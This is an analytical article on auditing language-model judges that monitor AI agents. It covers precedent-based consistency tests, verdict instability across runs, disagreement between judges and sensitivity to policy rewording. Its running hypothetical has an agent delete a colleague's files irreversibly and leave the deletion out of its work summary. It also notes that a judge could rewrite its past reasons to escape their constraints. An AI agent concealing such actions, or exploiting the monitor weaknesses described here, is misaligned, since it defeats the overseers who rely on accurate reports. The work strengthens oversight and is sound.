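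Van Woerkom and colleagues count consistent cases rather than pairs, which is a much harsher measure. If a judge returns "violation" for 50 of 51 cases with identical factors and "allowed" for the other, 50 of the 1,275 pairs are contradictory, or about 4%. But every case contradicts at least one other, so the share of consistent cases is zero. The single "allowed" verdict may only reflect the judge's tendency to give different verdicts when it sees the same case again. Running both cases of a contradictory pair several more times would show whether the contradiction is stable.

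### An audit of real decisions

In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) carried out such an audit on COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They used COMPAS scores and criminal histories that the news outlet ProPublica had published for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They described 11,671 records by age, age at first arrest, sex, number of previous offences and whether the person had a partner. They then checked whether a defendant who was at least as risky as another on all five factors received at least as high a score.

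At most 1% of records were consistent on COMPAS's raw risk scores, and at most 14% even when the scores were reduced to low, medium and high. Van Woerkom and colleagues did not conclude that COMPAS was erratic, because the program also uses information that ProPublica never received, such as a scale for drug problems. A defendant who looks less risky on the five published characteristics may therefore deserve the higher score.

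Van Woerkom and colleagues got a different result for the program's recommended level of supervision, which depends mainly on risk scores that are in the data. The share of consistent records was 84% with raw scores and 100% with decile scores, which sort defendants into ten bands. That increase should be impossible, because sorting numbers into bands keeps them in the same order and so cannot remove a contradiction. The cause was an error in the dataset. One defendant with a raw score of 0.14 was in band 7, while another with a lower score of 0.11 was in band 8. Researchers had studied this dataset for years, but they know of nobody who had noticed the error.

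The audit was mostly useful as a check on the records. Missing inputs created contradictions that probably weren't real, and a conversion error hid other contradictions. Someone who audits a policy judge faces the same risks, and should describe each case using the inputs the judge actually received.

### Facts that come in degrees

The COMPAS audit used ages and numbers of offences, which are matters of degree. For these, the result model replaces "has the factor" with "is at least as far along the scale". Van Woerkom and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old with five previous offences whom a court has classified as high risk. If youth and previous offences both point towards reoffending, the court must also classify a 24-year-old with ten offences as high risk. The earlier decision does not bind it in the case of a 45-year-old with seven offences, because the greater age points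 towards a lower risk.

Similarly, suppose a judge found a violation when an agent deleted 40 files that had a day-old backup. That decision would bind a case with 60 files and a week-old backup, but not one with 60 files and an hour-old backup, because the newer backup makes the deletion less serious. The tester has to know only that more files and older backups make a deletion worse, not how many files make it serious. However, using exact values leaves fewer comparable pairs, because cases can differ in more ways.

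Facts can also interact. In Prakken and Sartor's example, which van Woerkom and colleagues quote, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. A model that treats rain and heat separately would then bind a decision that it should leave open. Horty and Bench-Capon reply to a similar example by making the combination a separate factor, which works only if the analyst has noticed the interaction.

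### Precedents that conflict

Horty's models start from a consistent record and test whether a new decision would keep it consistent, but a real judge's log will probably contain contradictions from the beginning. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) illustrates the problem with two invented trade secret cases. In the first, the plaintiff had taken security measures and won, even though it had disclosed the secret and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. In the second, the plaintiff lost even though it had taken security measures, the defendant had used deception, and the only factor against the plaintiff was that the product could be reverse-engineered. If a third dispute has all four factors, the first precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and the second requires a loss.

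When precedents conflict, courts can follow the most recent decision of the highest court. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turn this rule into a procedure. It discards decisions that a later court has overruled and some that a court made in ignorance of a binding precedent, then picks the highest court's most recent remaining decision. They prove that the procedure gives a single answer if any binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's decisions count as simultaneous.

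A company could copy this by ranking its human appeals team above the model and newer decisions above older ones. But simultaneous decisions would be a bigger problem than they are for courts. Di Florio and colleagues suggest treating decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the second court would not have had time to read the first decision. A policy judge may handle thousands of cases in parallel, none of which could have served as a precedent for the others. The latest decision may also be a stray error, which the procedure would turn into the rule.

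### Overruling and rereading

When a court overrules a precedent, it removes the case and its ranking from the record "root and branch", as Mullins puts it. When a court distinguishes a precedent, the precedent stays and the new decision adds its own ranking. In the deletion example, a judge that allows the disclosed deletion leaves irreversibility ranked above the backup. If the company overrules the precedent instead, that ranking disappears, and the judge may allow even the concealed deletion without contradicting an earlier decision.

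A court that wants to avoid a precedent can also reinterpret it. Mullins describes how the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, narrowed an old doctrine that made employees rather than employers liable for injuries to fellow employees. The court read earlier precedents as applying only when the two employees were engaged in the same activity. A policy judge could similarly allow the vague-request deletion by attributing the original violation to v1 and v2 together, although the recorded reason was v1 alone.

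Mullins proves that if courts may reread every precedent in this way, the reason model collapses into the result model. Courts can expand each reason until it includes all the winner's factors, and the original explanations no longer bind anyone. Horty replies that such rereading is disguised overruling. Mullins agrees, but considers it a limited form because the later court has to keep the facts and outcome of the precedent. In the deletion example, the judge would still have to find a violation in the concealed deletion, which contains both v1 and v2. For a monitoring record, the sensible policy is to store the original reason permanently and to treat any change to it as a partial overruling that a person must approve. Otherwise a judge could rewrite its past explanations whenever they would constrain a new decision.

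### Consistent mistakes

A judge that always answers "allowed" never contradicts itself, so it would pass the log audit. A less extreme judge can also pass despite being wrong if it makes a mistake early and follows it in later cases. Common law courts accept some of this risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, later courts must follow earlier decisions even if those decisions were wrong under the law at the time.

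The deletion example shows how far one mistake can spread. The five factors form 24 combinations, excluding those in which the agent both concealed and disclosed the deletion. If the judge had wrongly allowed the original deletion because of the backup, consistency would require it to allow the 8 combinations with a backup and no concealment. Even a stale backup would then excuse any irreversible, unrequested deletion that the agent did not hide.

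A judge can still distinguish a bad precedent if the new case has an additional factor against the agent, such as concealment. A person with the authority to overrule the precedent can also remove it, but someone has to find it among thousands of entries first. Van Woerkom and colleagues define a landmark as a case that sets a new precedent because no other case already determines its outcome. In the COMPAS data, a relatively small number of landmarks determined the outcome of almost all the other cases. If the same is true of a judge's log, reviewers could check the landmarks first and catch the mistakes that would affect the most later decisions.

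### Wrong factors

The test's most serious weakness is that it assumes the factors are labeled correctly. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's files and finishes with a summary of its work that leaves out the deletion. If the labeler sees a summary and records "disclosed", an unjustified "allowed" verdict will look like a legitimate distinction, and the audit will find no contradiction. If the labeler instead overlooks a real disclosure, the audit can find a contradiction where the judge was right.

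A factor missing from the list has the same effect as one the labeller overlooked. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that their theory relies on the factors "capturing all significant nuances", and note that "left her job" may be too coarse if it matters whether the person resigned. They also accept that assigning factors may require subjective judgement, so two careful people could label the same log differently and get different contradiction rates.

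This is especially dangerous when one model both labels the factors and returns the verdict. If it misreads the agent's summary as a disclosure, that one error produces both the wrong verdict and the factor that appears to justify it. A company can check for this by having people label a sample of the original trajectories without seeing the verdicts, then repeating the audit with their labels.

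## Do judges repeat their own verdicts and agree with one another?

A judge may give contradictory verdicts on two similar cases only because its verdicts vary from run to run. Comparing verdicts on similar cases therefore requires knowing how often the judge changes its verdict on the same case, and how often a different judge would disagree with it.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 500 questions drawn from real court cases. The models received the facts and both sides' arguments, and had to decide who should win. When given exactly the same question more than once, they sometimes favoured different parties. Newer judges still do this, but how often depends heavily on what they are judging.

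### Why identical input can give different verdicts

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 1, it picks at random according to those probabilities, so a judge that gives "violation" a probability of 60% will return that verdict in about six runs out of ten. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so every run should be identical.

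In practice it often doesn't, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The article, in a passage Simon Willison quotes, gives the main cause as changing server load, which changes the batch size. A judge's verdict on the same case can therefore vary with how busy the servers are.

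These rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, which is likely in a close case. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, one different word near the start can also lead to a different argument and verdict.

Some evaluators never set the judge's temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source safety evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code left its grader's temperature unset, so the provider applied its default of 1, and items near the pass/fail boundary changed verdict between identical runs.

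### How often verdicts change

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the most detailed data on repeated runs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question.

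Almost none of the questions had a rate near that average. On 14 of them, 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the overall rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one question stayed at 50%.

Yagubyan's figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary judging. The two answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order changed at random between runs, so the order may explain some of the changed verdicts. On the other hand, the figures give the share of verdicts that depart from the majority, which is lower than repeat disagreement, the rate at which pairs of runs differ. If a judge prefers the same answer in 45 of 50 runs, 10% of its verdicts depart from the majority, but two runs picked at random will disagree about 18% of the time.

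*Reliability without Validity* covers more and newer judges, some released in early 2026. It repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature 0 for 16 judges. On a scale where 1 means perfect repetition, the judges averaged 0.943 on the chatbot conversations of MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so judges that reason before answering might repeat their verdicts more or less often.

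Temperature 0 also reduces variation more for some models than for others. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score real answers from a company's chatbot ten times each for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Setting the temperature to 0 removed nearly all the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores. It barely helped the two Claude models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores became more variable. Completeness was the least stable criterion overall, perhaps because the prompt didn't specify how much an answer had to cover.

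Verdicts on plain yes-or-no questions can be far steadier. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four judges checked whether documents followed written instructions, such as a word limit or a requirement to sound constructive. Across 90 runs at temperature 0, average agreement was above 99% for every group of instructions, but the smallest judge's agreement fell to 88.6% on some questions that combined several requirements.

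The difference between 99% and Yagubyan's results probably comes more from the questions than from the judges. In Yagubyan's data, the type of task explained about 31% of the variation in instability, and the choice between the two judge models explained almost none. A company therefore can't take a repeat rate from a public benchmark and apply it to its own agent. An overall average from the company's own data can also mislead. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 actions, of which 980 are routine and 20 are close calls. If it departs from its usual verdict 0.5% of the time on the routine actions and 40% of the time on the close calls, the average is only 1.3%. That average would look reassuring even though the judge's verdicts were close to random on the actions that most needed judgement.

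### What majority voting repairs

The obvious remedy is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement with that majority took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%.

Hard cases need many runs because taking a majority vote helps little when a judge's verdicts are almost evenly split. If a judge returns its less common verdict 10% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will give that verdict about 3% of the time. If the split is 55 to 45, the majority will give the less common verdict 43% of the time with three runs and 37% of the time with 11.

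A better use of repeated runs is to find close cases. Suppose a company runs its judge three times on each case and sends the case to a person unless all three verdicts match. A case with a 55 to 45 split would reach a person 74% of the time, but one with a 99 to 1 split would reach a person only 3% of the time.

Voting also recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge had an 80% chance of being right on every case, with errors falling at random, the majority of 11 runs would be right 99% of the time. If it instead always got the same 20% of cases wrong, the majority would be right 80% of the time, regardless of the number of runs.

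Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how strongly errors coincide when copies of one model vote together, and uses that correlation to predict the accuracy of the group. A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If the correlation between votes is ρ, then K votes carry about as much information as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

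independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, 11 votes are worth fewer than two independent ones. The paper concludes that majority voting does not reliably improve judges in general.

A judge can repeat its verdicts consistently and still be biased and inaccurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges, with a score of 0.992, but it was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position and had one of the lowest levels of agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench.

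### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

Shergadwala also checked whether the judges gave the same reasons each time. The judges read performance reviews and career statements that four models had written for 80 invented employees. For each question, Shergadwala extracted the key evidence from the judge's explanation, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped explanations with matching evidence. Stability was the share of runs in the largest group.

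When the question was whether a review stayed within 200 words, that share was only 19%. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the review both times. At least one of those counts is wrong, so the judge was not reaching the same verdict by counting correctly each time. A few lines of code would count the words perfectly, and Shergadwala recommends using code for every rule that a program can check.

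Other low scores are less worrying. When judges assessed whether a career statement was action-oriented, only 35% of explanations fell in the largest group, partly because judges cited different words on different runs. A statement can contain several action-oriented words, any of which would be a fair example. The grouping was also strict, so it may have counted some rewordings of one reason as different reasons. Stability was usually above 90% when the evidence was a particular phrase or item judges could find in the text.

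Unstable reasons become a serious problem if the company treats past decisions as precedents under Horty's reason model. In the earlier file-deletion example, the judge cited the irreversible command, and that reason also required finding a violation in the vague-request case. If the judge had cited the missing request on another run, the vague-request case would have stayed open. If the company logs the explanation from only one run, the reason that binds later cases would therefore depend on chance. Before recording a reason as a precedent, the company should run the judge several times and have a person choose between the reasons it gives.

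### Agreement between judges on a specification

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still disagree with other judges. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested agreement between judges in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, using OpenAI's Model Spec. They generated requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full specification, a request and an OpenAI model's reply, then labelled the reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers counted both non-compliant and ambiguous labels as flags.

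Across 5,000 replies, Claude flagged 48.1%, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, two judges agreed on 72% of replies, compared with about 52% expected by chance at these flagging rates. That gives a Fleiss kappa, the version of kappa for three or more judges, of 0.42. Two of the three pairs disagree whenever the judges split, so an average disagreement rate of 28% per pair means that the judges split on about 42% of replies and were unanimous on only about 58%.

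Some of this disagreement arises because some judges are stricter than others. If Claude had flagged every reply that o3 flagged, the two would have disagreed only on the extra 12.6% that Claude flagged, but they disagreed on 32.5%. The same calculation works for the other pairs.

| Pair | Disagreed on | Due to different flag rates | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 32.5% | 12.6 points | 19.9 points |
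| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 11.6 points | 16.0 points |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 1.0 point | 22.2 points |

Strictness in this sense accounts for about 30% of the disagreement. The clearest example is o3 and Gemini, which flagged almost the same number of replies but often flagged different ones. If Claude were made more lenient so that its flag rate matched the others', most of the disagreement would remain.

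The remaining 70% is a mixture of noise and different readings of the policy. The examples Zhang and colleagues examined point mainly to different readings. In one, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude flagged it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the specification's requirement for factual accuracy. The specification doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate, so both readings are defensible.

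Claude was more lenient in another example, where a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and the model gave a simplified educational version. Claude passed the response, while o3 flagged the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues found no judge that was consistently strict or lenient, and they suggest using such disagreements to find clauses that need clearer definitions or more examples.

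Noise may still cause more of the disagreement than the examples suggest. If two judges read the policy the same way but each departed from its usual verdict 13% of the time, they would disagree on about 23% of replies, as o3 and Gemini did. Yagubyan measured roughly that much instability at temperature 1 on deliberately close comparisons, and these requests were deliberately difficult too. The judges' explanations can't rule this out, because Shergadwala found that explanations can change from run to run. Running each judge several times on the same replies would help distinguish noise from different readings of the policy. If o3 passes the curriculum every time and Claude flags it every time, the two judges disagree about the policy.

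### Swapping the judge

Average scores can hide these disagreements. Ahmed and colleagues scored models against their developers' specifications, first with the developer's own model as the judge and then with the average of three judges from different companies. The overall scores were similar. But similar averages don't show that the judges would give a particular reply the same verdict, because two judges can each pass 80% of replies and fail different ones.

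Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found larger shifts. They extracted rules from 11 documents, including AI developers' specifications and financial regulations, and tested whether models followed them, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. They then had a Google judge and an OpenAI judge rescore some of the replies. On a compliance scale from 0 to 1, the Google judge averaged 0.037 higher than Claude and the OpenAI judge 0.098 lower. For one model, the highest and lowest scores were 0.216 apart.

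The ranking of the models barely changed. The Google and OpenAI judges put them in the same order, and Claude's order differed only over two models that were 0.02 apart. Rhodes and Singer conclude that users can trust the ranking but should report a score with its range across judges. A stable ranking helps someone choosing between models, but it is much less useful for monitoring. A monitor has to allow or block each action, so a stricter judge changes what happens to users even if it would rank every agent in the same order. GPT-4o's rate of violating the firmest rules in OpenAI's specification was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge.

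Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the replies. It was 84% for the Claude models and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied less often. Rhodes and Singer attribute this to weaker models producing more borderline replies. If so, judges will disagree more about the agents that most need supervision.

Agreement between judges also depends on the subject of the policy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six judges to sort requests into safe, unsafe and dual-use (open to both good and bad uses). No judge labeled more than about 7% of requests about violence, crime and similar harms as safe. But for requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, Llama 3.3 labeled 81% as safe and Gemma 3 labeled 13% as safe.

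Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most replies to that second group of requests unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were much more lenient. Haiku's rule is understandable, but nobody had written it down. A company should state in its policy whether the rule applies.

A panel of different models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes, which repeated runs of a single model can't do. But combining the judges' verdicts can also hide disagreement over a policy. Zhang and colleagues took the requests that divided OpenAI's models most and measured how often all five models' replies were flagged. This happened on 9.7% of requests when a flag required a majority of the three judges, and on 49.4% when any one judge was enough. A company that saved only the majority verdict would have no record that its judges disagreed.

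### How people compare

People disagree too, sometimes more than the models do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates decided whether defendants could go free on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or had to post bail. Since no two magistrates decided the same case, the study matched cases with similar charges, ages and criminal histories. A magistrate made the same decision in two similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates made the same decision in similar cases only about 55% of the time.

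These numbers can't be compared directly with a language model's repeat rate. The matched cases were similar but not identical, and the data left out facts the magistrates knew, such as how violent an assault had been. Both problems make the magistrates look less consistent than they were. Manchanda and colleagues also removed about 18% of cases because no simple model of the magistrate's past decisions could explain them, which probably makes the magistrates look more consistent. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure because both have the same flaws.

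Like the language model judges, the magistrates disagreed with one another in consistent ways. Simple decision rules reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates, but the rules differed between magistrates. For two of them, the rules gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Much of the inconsistency between magistrates therefore came from steady differences in how they treated certain defendants, which would remain if each magistrate decided again.

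Human annotators are a closer comparison, because several people judge the same item. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which people agreed on 81% of comparisons in MT-Bench and 66% in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers. The two models in Yagubyan's study preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 questions (76%), which is between those two figures. The items were different and there were few questions, so this is only weak evidence that models agree with one another about as often as people do.

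Even if the rates are similar, the consequences differ. When 21 magistrates share the work, an unusually harsh one affects only some defendants, and comparison with colleagues' decisions can reveal the difference. A company that uses one model applies the same reading of the policy to everyone. This treats users more equally, but a misreading affects all of them and can't be detected from the model's verdicts alone. If a second model or a person also judged a sample of cases, disagreements with the first model could reveal some of these mistakes.

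## Does rewording the policy change the verdict?

Companies often revise their policies without meaning to change any rule. An editor might turn passive sentences into active ones or gather scattered exceptions at the top of the page. If an edit like this changes how the model judges some cases, two identical cases could get different verdicts because one arrived after the edit.

Weng and colleagues gave judges the same agent trajectories under different versions of a safety policy. For four small judges, harmless rewording changed a few percent more verdicts than rerunning the judge on identical text did. It had no measurable effect on the one large judge they tested.

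### One set of trajectories, many versions of the policy

The trajectories came from two public, human-labelled collections, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 model) judged subsets of 200 to 300. The judges labelled each trajectory "safe" or "unsafe" under a six-criterion policy. One criterion forbids sharing user data beyond what the trajectory shows to be authorised.

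A separate model then reworded the policy. Three kinds of rewording were meant to preserve its meaning. Applied to the rule "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", they work as follows:

- Changing the sentence structure makes private information the subject of the sentence.
- Substituting synonyms turns "must not" into "is prohibited from".
- Moving the exception to the front starts with the permission, so that sharing is acceptable after verified authorisation and is otherwise a violation.

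Two other rewordings changed the meaning slightly, for example by softening "must not" to "should avoid".

Three annotators checked the equivalent versions on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour it covers, its exceptions, who has to justify the action, the default verdict when the facts are uncertain, and how serious a risk must be. A version passed only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the model rewrote the others until they passed.

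Each judge received the original policy three times and each rewording once, at temperature 0. The last four columns of the table give excess flip rates in percentage points.

| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
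| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Moving exceptions was the most disruptive change for three of the four small judges, although GPT-5.4-mini's 2.7-point effect could be due to chance. Weng and colleagues report DeepSeek's 9.1-point effect as the largest, but changing sentence structure had a 10.4-point effect on Gemini. When they collected the data again, Gemini's effect fell to about 2 points, while the effect of moving exceptions persisted, at 9.5 points for DeepSeek and 5.7 for Haiku.

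The figures for Gemini also leave out many replies that the researchers' program couldn't read as verdicts. Counting each unreadable reply to a reworded policy as a flip would raise Gemini's overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

One of DeepSeek's flips involved an agent that found a public health article and republished it on a blog. Human annotators had labelled the trajectory safe. DeepSeek gave the same label on all three repeats and after the change in sentence structure, but returned "unsafe" when synonyms replaced some of the policy's words and when the exception moved to the front. In the latter case, its explanation treated the published article as private information that the agent had shared without authorisation.

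### From a strict policy to a lenient one

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same six kinds of risk, to check that the judges weren't ignoring the policy. Under the strict version, sharing user data was unsafe unless the user had approved that exact recipient, and the judge had to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient version, sharing was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or significant harm, and the judge was told to lean towards "safe".

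The switch changed 32% of Haiku's verdicts, 35% of Gemini's, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 70.5% of DeepSeek's. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe".

In Weng and colleagues' data, DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient and about 8.5% when it was reworded with the same meaning. The 8.5% includes disagreement between repeated runs. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. The small judges can tell the two kinds of change apart, but they make some mistakes.

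A verdict can also change in the right direction when it shouldn't change. ASSEBench's annotators labelled each trajectory under a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues call a case clear if the two labels match. When the policy became more lenient, the four small judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on clear cases. Each time, one of the judge's two verdicts contradicts the human label. Some changes may be justified, since ASSEBench's two standards may not match the two policies. But a company that relaxes a rule should read a sample of the changed verdicts as well as check their direction.

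*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) scores this behaviour the opposite way. It measures how often a verdict stays the same under conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules, and counts a high rate as robustness. This makes sense for a criterion with a definite answer, such as whether a reply includes a date. But a policy judge with a high score might be ignoring the strictness the company chose.

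### Do flips on clear cases show more than noise?

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if the case is clear and the rewording keeps the policy's meaning. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of the small judges' flips and 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's. Weng and colleagues cite the 31% as evidence that a more capable judge still fails. But unlike the excess flip rate, this share doesn't subtract how often a judge disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same, and GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict slightly less often after a rewording than on identical repeats.

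Of GPT-5.6-sol's verdict flips, 31% occurred on clear cases with equivalent rewordings. This is no evidence of anything beyond noise, because flips scattered at random would give a share of about 40%. The calculation used 100 clear and 50 ambiguous cases, each under five rewordings, three of them equivalent. Of the 750 comparisons, 300 (40%) therefore paired a clear case with an equivalent rewording.

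The excess flip rate on clear cases is a better test because it subtracts the noise. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini's readable verdicts, all statistically distinguishable from zero. So rewording changes some verdicts that should be easy, at least for small judges.

Rewording can change a judge's verdicts even when the excess is zero or negative. Suppose that on a close call a judge returns "unsafe" 40% of the time under the original policy and never under the reworded one. Two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), while a run of the original and a run of the reworded policy disagree only 40% of the time. The excess is −8 points, even though the rewording eliminated every "unsafe" verdict.

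Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, also warn that rewording can't lower a judge's agreement much further if the judge often gives different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. They don't interpret results for judges whose repeat agreement is below 90%. GPT-5.6-sol's is about 94%, so its result meets that threshold, but the average could still hide changes on a few close calls. We could detect those changes by running each version of the policy several times on every case and comparing how often the judge returns "unsafe".

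### Evidence from other judging tasks

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items. They reworded the question rather than a policy, for example asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". Rewording reduced agreement, beyond the disagreement found when the same wording was repeated, by 5.7 points on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies, 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 on rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

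The yes-or-no factual question most resembles a policy verdict, and the 5.7-point loss on it is close to what Weng and colleagues found for small judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newer judges, lost only 1.6 points on it. No independent reviewer checked that the paired questions meant the same thing, and the study included no OpenAI models.

It is unclear from the two studies whether rewording affects ambiguous cases more than clear ones. For the three small judges other than Gemini, Weng and colleagues found nearly the same excess on both. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which asked models what an automated verifier could check, found that neutral rewording flipped a much larger share of labels on borderline items than on clear ones: 33% versus 5% for Claude Opus, and 44% versus 7% for GPT-4o.

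Different definitions of ambiguity may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues call a case ambiguous when strict and lenient human standards give different answers, but such a case may be easy for a judge to decide under the particular policy it receives. A company looking for the verdicts most sensitive to wording should therefore include cases where the judge's verdict changes between repeated runs of the same prompt.

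### Is moving an exception really harmless?

Weng and colleagues treat the order of a policy's clauses as irrelevant to its meaning, but their example changes more than the order. The original rule only forbids sharing private information without authorisation, while the reworded rule also says that authorised sharing is acceptable. If an authorised disclosure helped someone commit fraud, a judge might read that addition as a permission that conflicts with the policy's rule against fraud.

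The synonym example has a similar flaw. It replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", but a court order can authorise a disclosure without the person's consent. If the rewordings in the experiment resembled these examples, some of the flips may have been reasonable responses to small changes in meaning that three annotators missed.

The moved exceptions matter most for DeepSeek. Without them, its excess flip rates are 1.2 points for sentence structure and 0.6 for synonyms, neither distinguishable from zero. Haiku's 3.5 points for sentence structure would remain. The result for moved exceptions is still a useful warning to companies, since an editor who rearranged a policy this way would probably think its meaning hadn't changed.

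A cleaner test added version numbers, review dates and similar notes to the policy, which clearly didn't change its rules. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of the small judges' verdicts changed. These rates include changes that would happen even if the same prompt were repeated, and DeepSeek's 5% is no higher than its rate on identical repeats. But 35 of the 43 changed verdicts went from "safe" to "unsafe", which suggests that official-looking notes made some judges stricter.

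A flip can also correct a mistake. In another of Weng and colleagues' examples, an agent rightly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge returned "unsafe" every time under the original policy. Moving an irrelevant exception changed the verdict to "safe", which was more accurate, even though the change showed that the judge was inconsistent. A company choosing between two wordings should therefore compare the verdicts from both with human labels instead of assuming that the original was right.

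### What the composite score measures

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × E + 0.3 × D + 0.3 × C)

E is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewordings, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the wrong direction. C is the share of flips after equivalent rewordings that fell on clear cases. A result below zero counts as zero.

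The weights reflect a subjective view of how serious each failure is. GPT-5.4-mini came first among the four small judges under nearly all of 2,000 random sets of weights. The choice of components matters more than the weights, because C doesn't subtract noise. The last column below drops C and scales up the other two weights so they still add up to 1.

| Judge | Published score | Score without C |
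|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.78 |

GPT-5.6-sol moves from second place to first, because its entire deduction comes from C. DeepSeek moves from "unreliable", the lowest of the four published grades, to a tie with Haiku. Gemini's ranges depend on how the researchers treat its unreadable replies.

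C is also the share of a judge's flips that fall on clear cases, so it doesn't reflect how often the judge flips. A judge with 3 flips in 750 comparisons, one of them on a clear case, loses as much for C as a judge with 300 flips, 100 of them on clear cases. Extra random flips on ambiguous cases would even improve a judge's score by lowering this share. Weng and colleagues publish the separate figures beside the score, and a company choosing a judge should use those.

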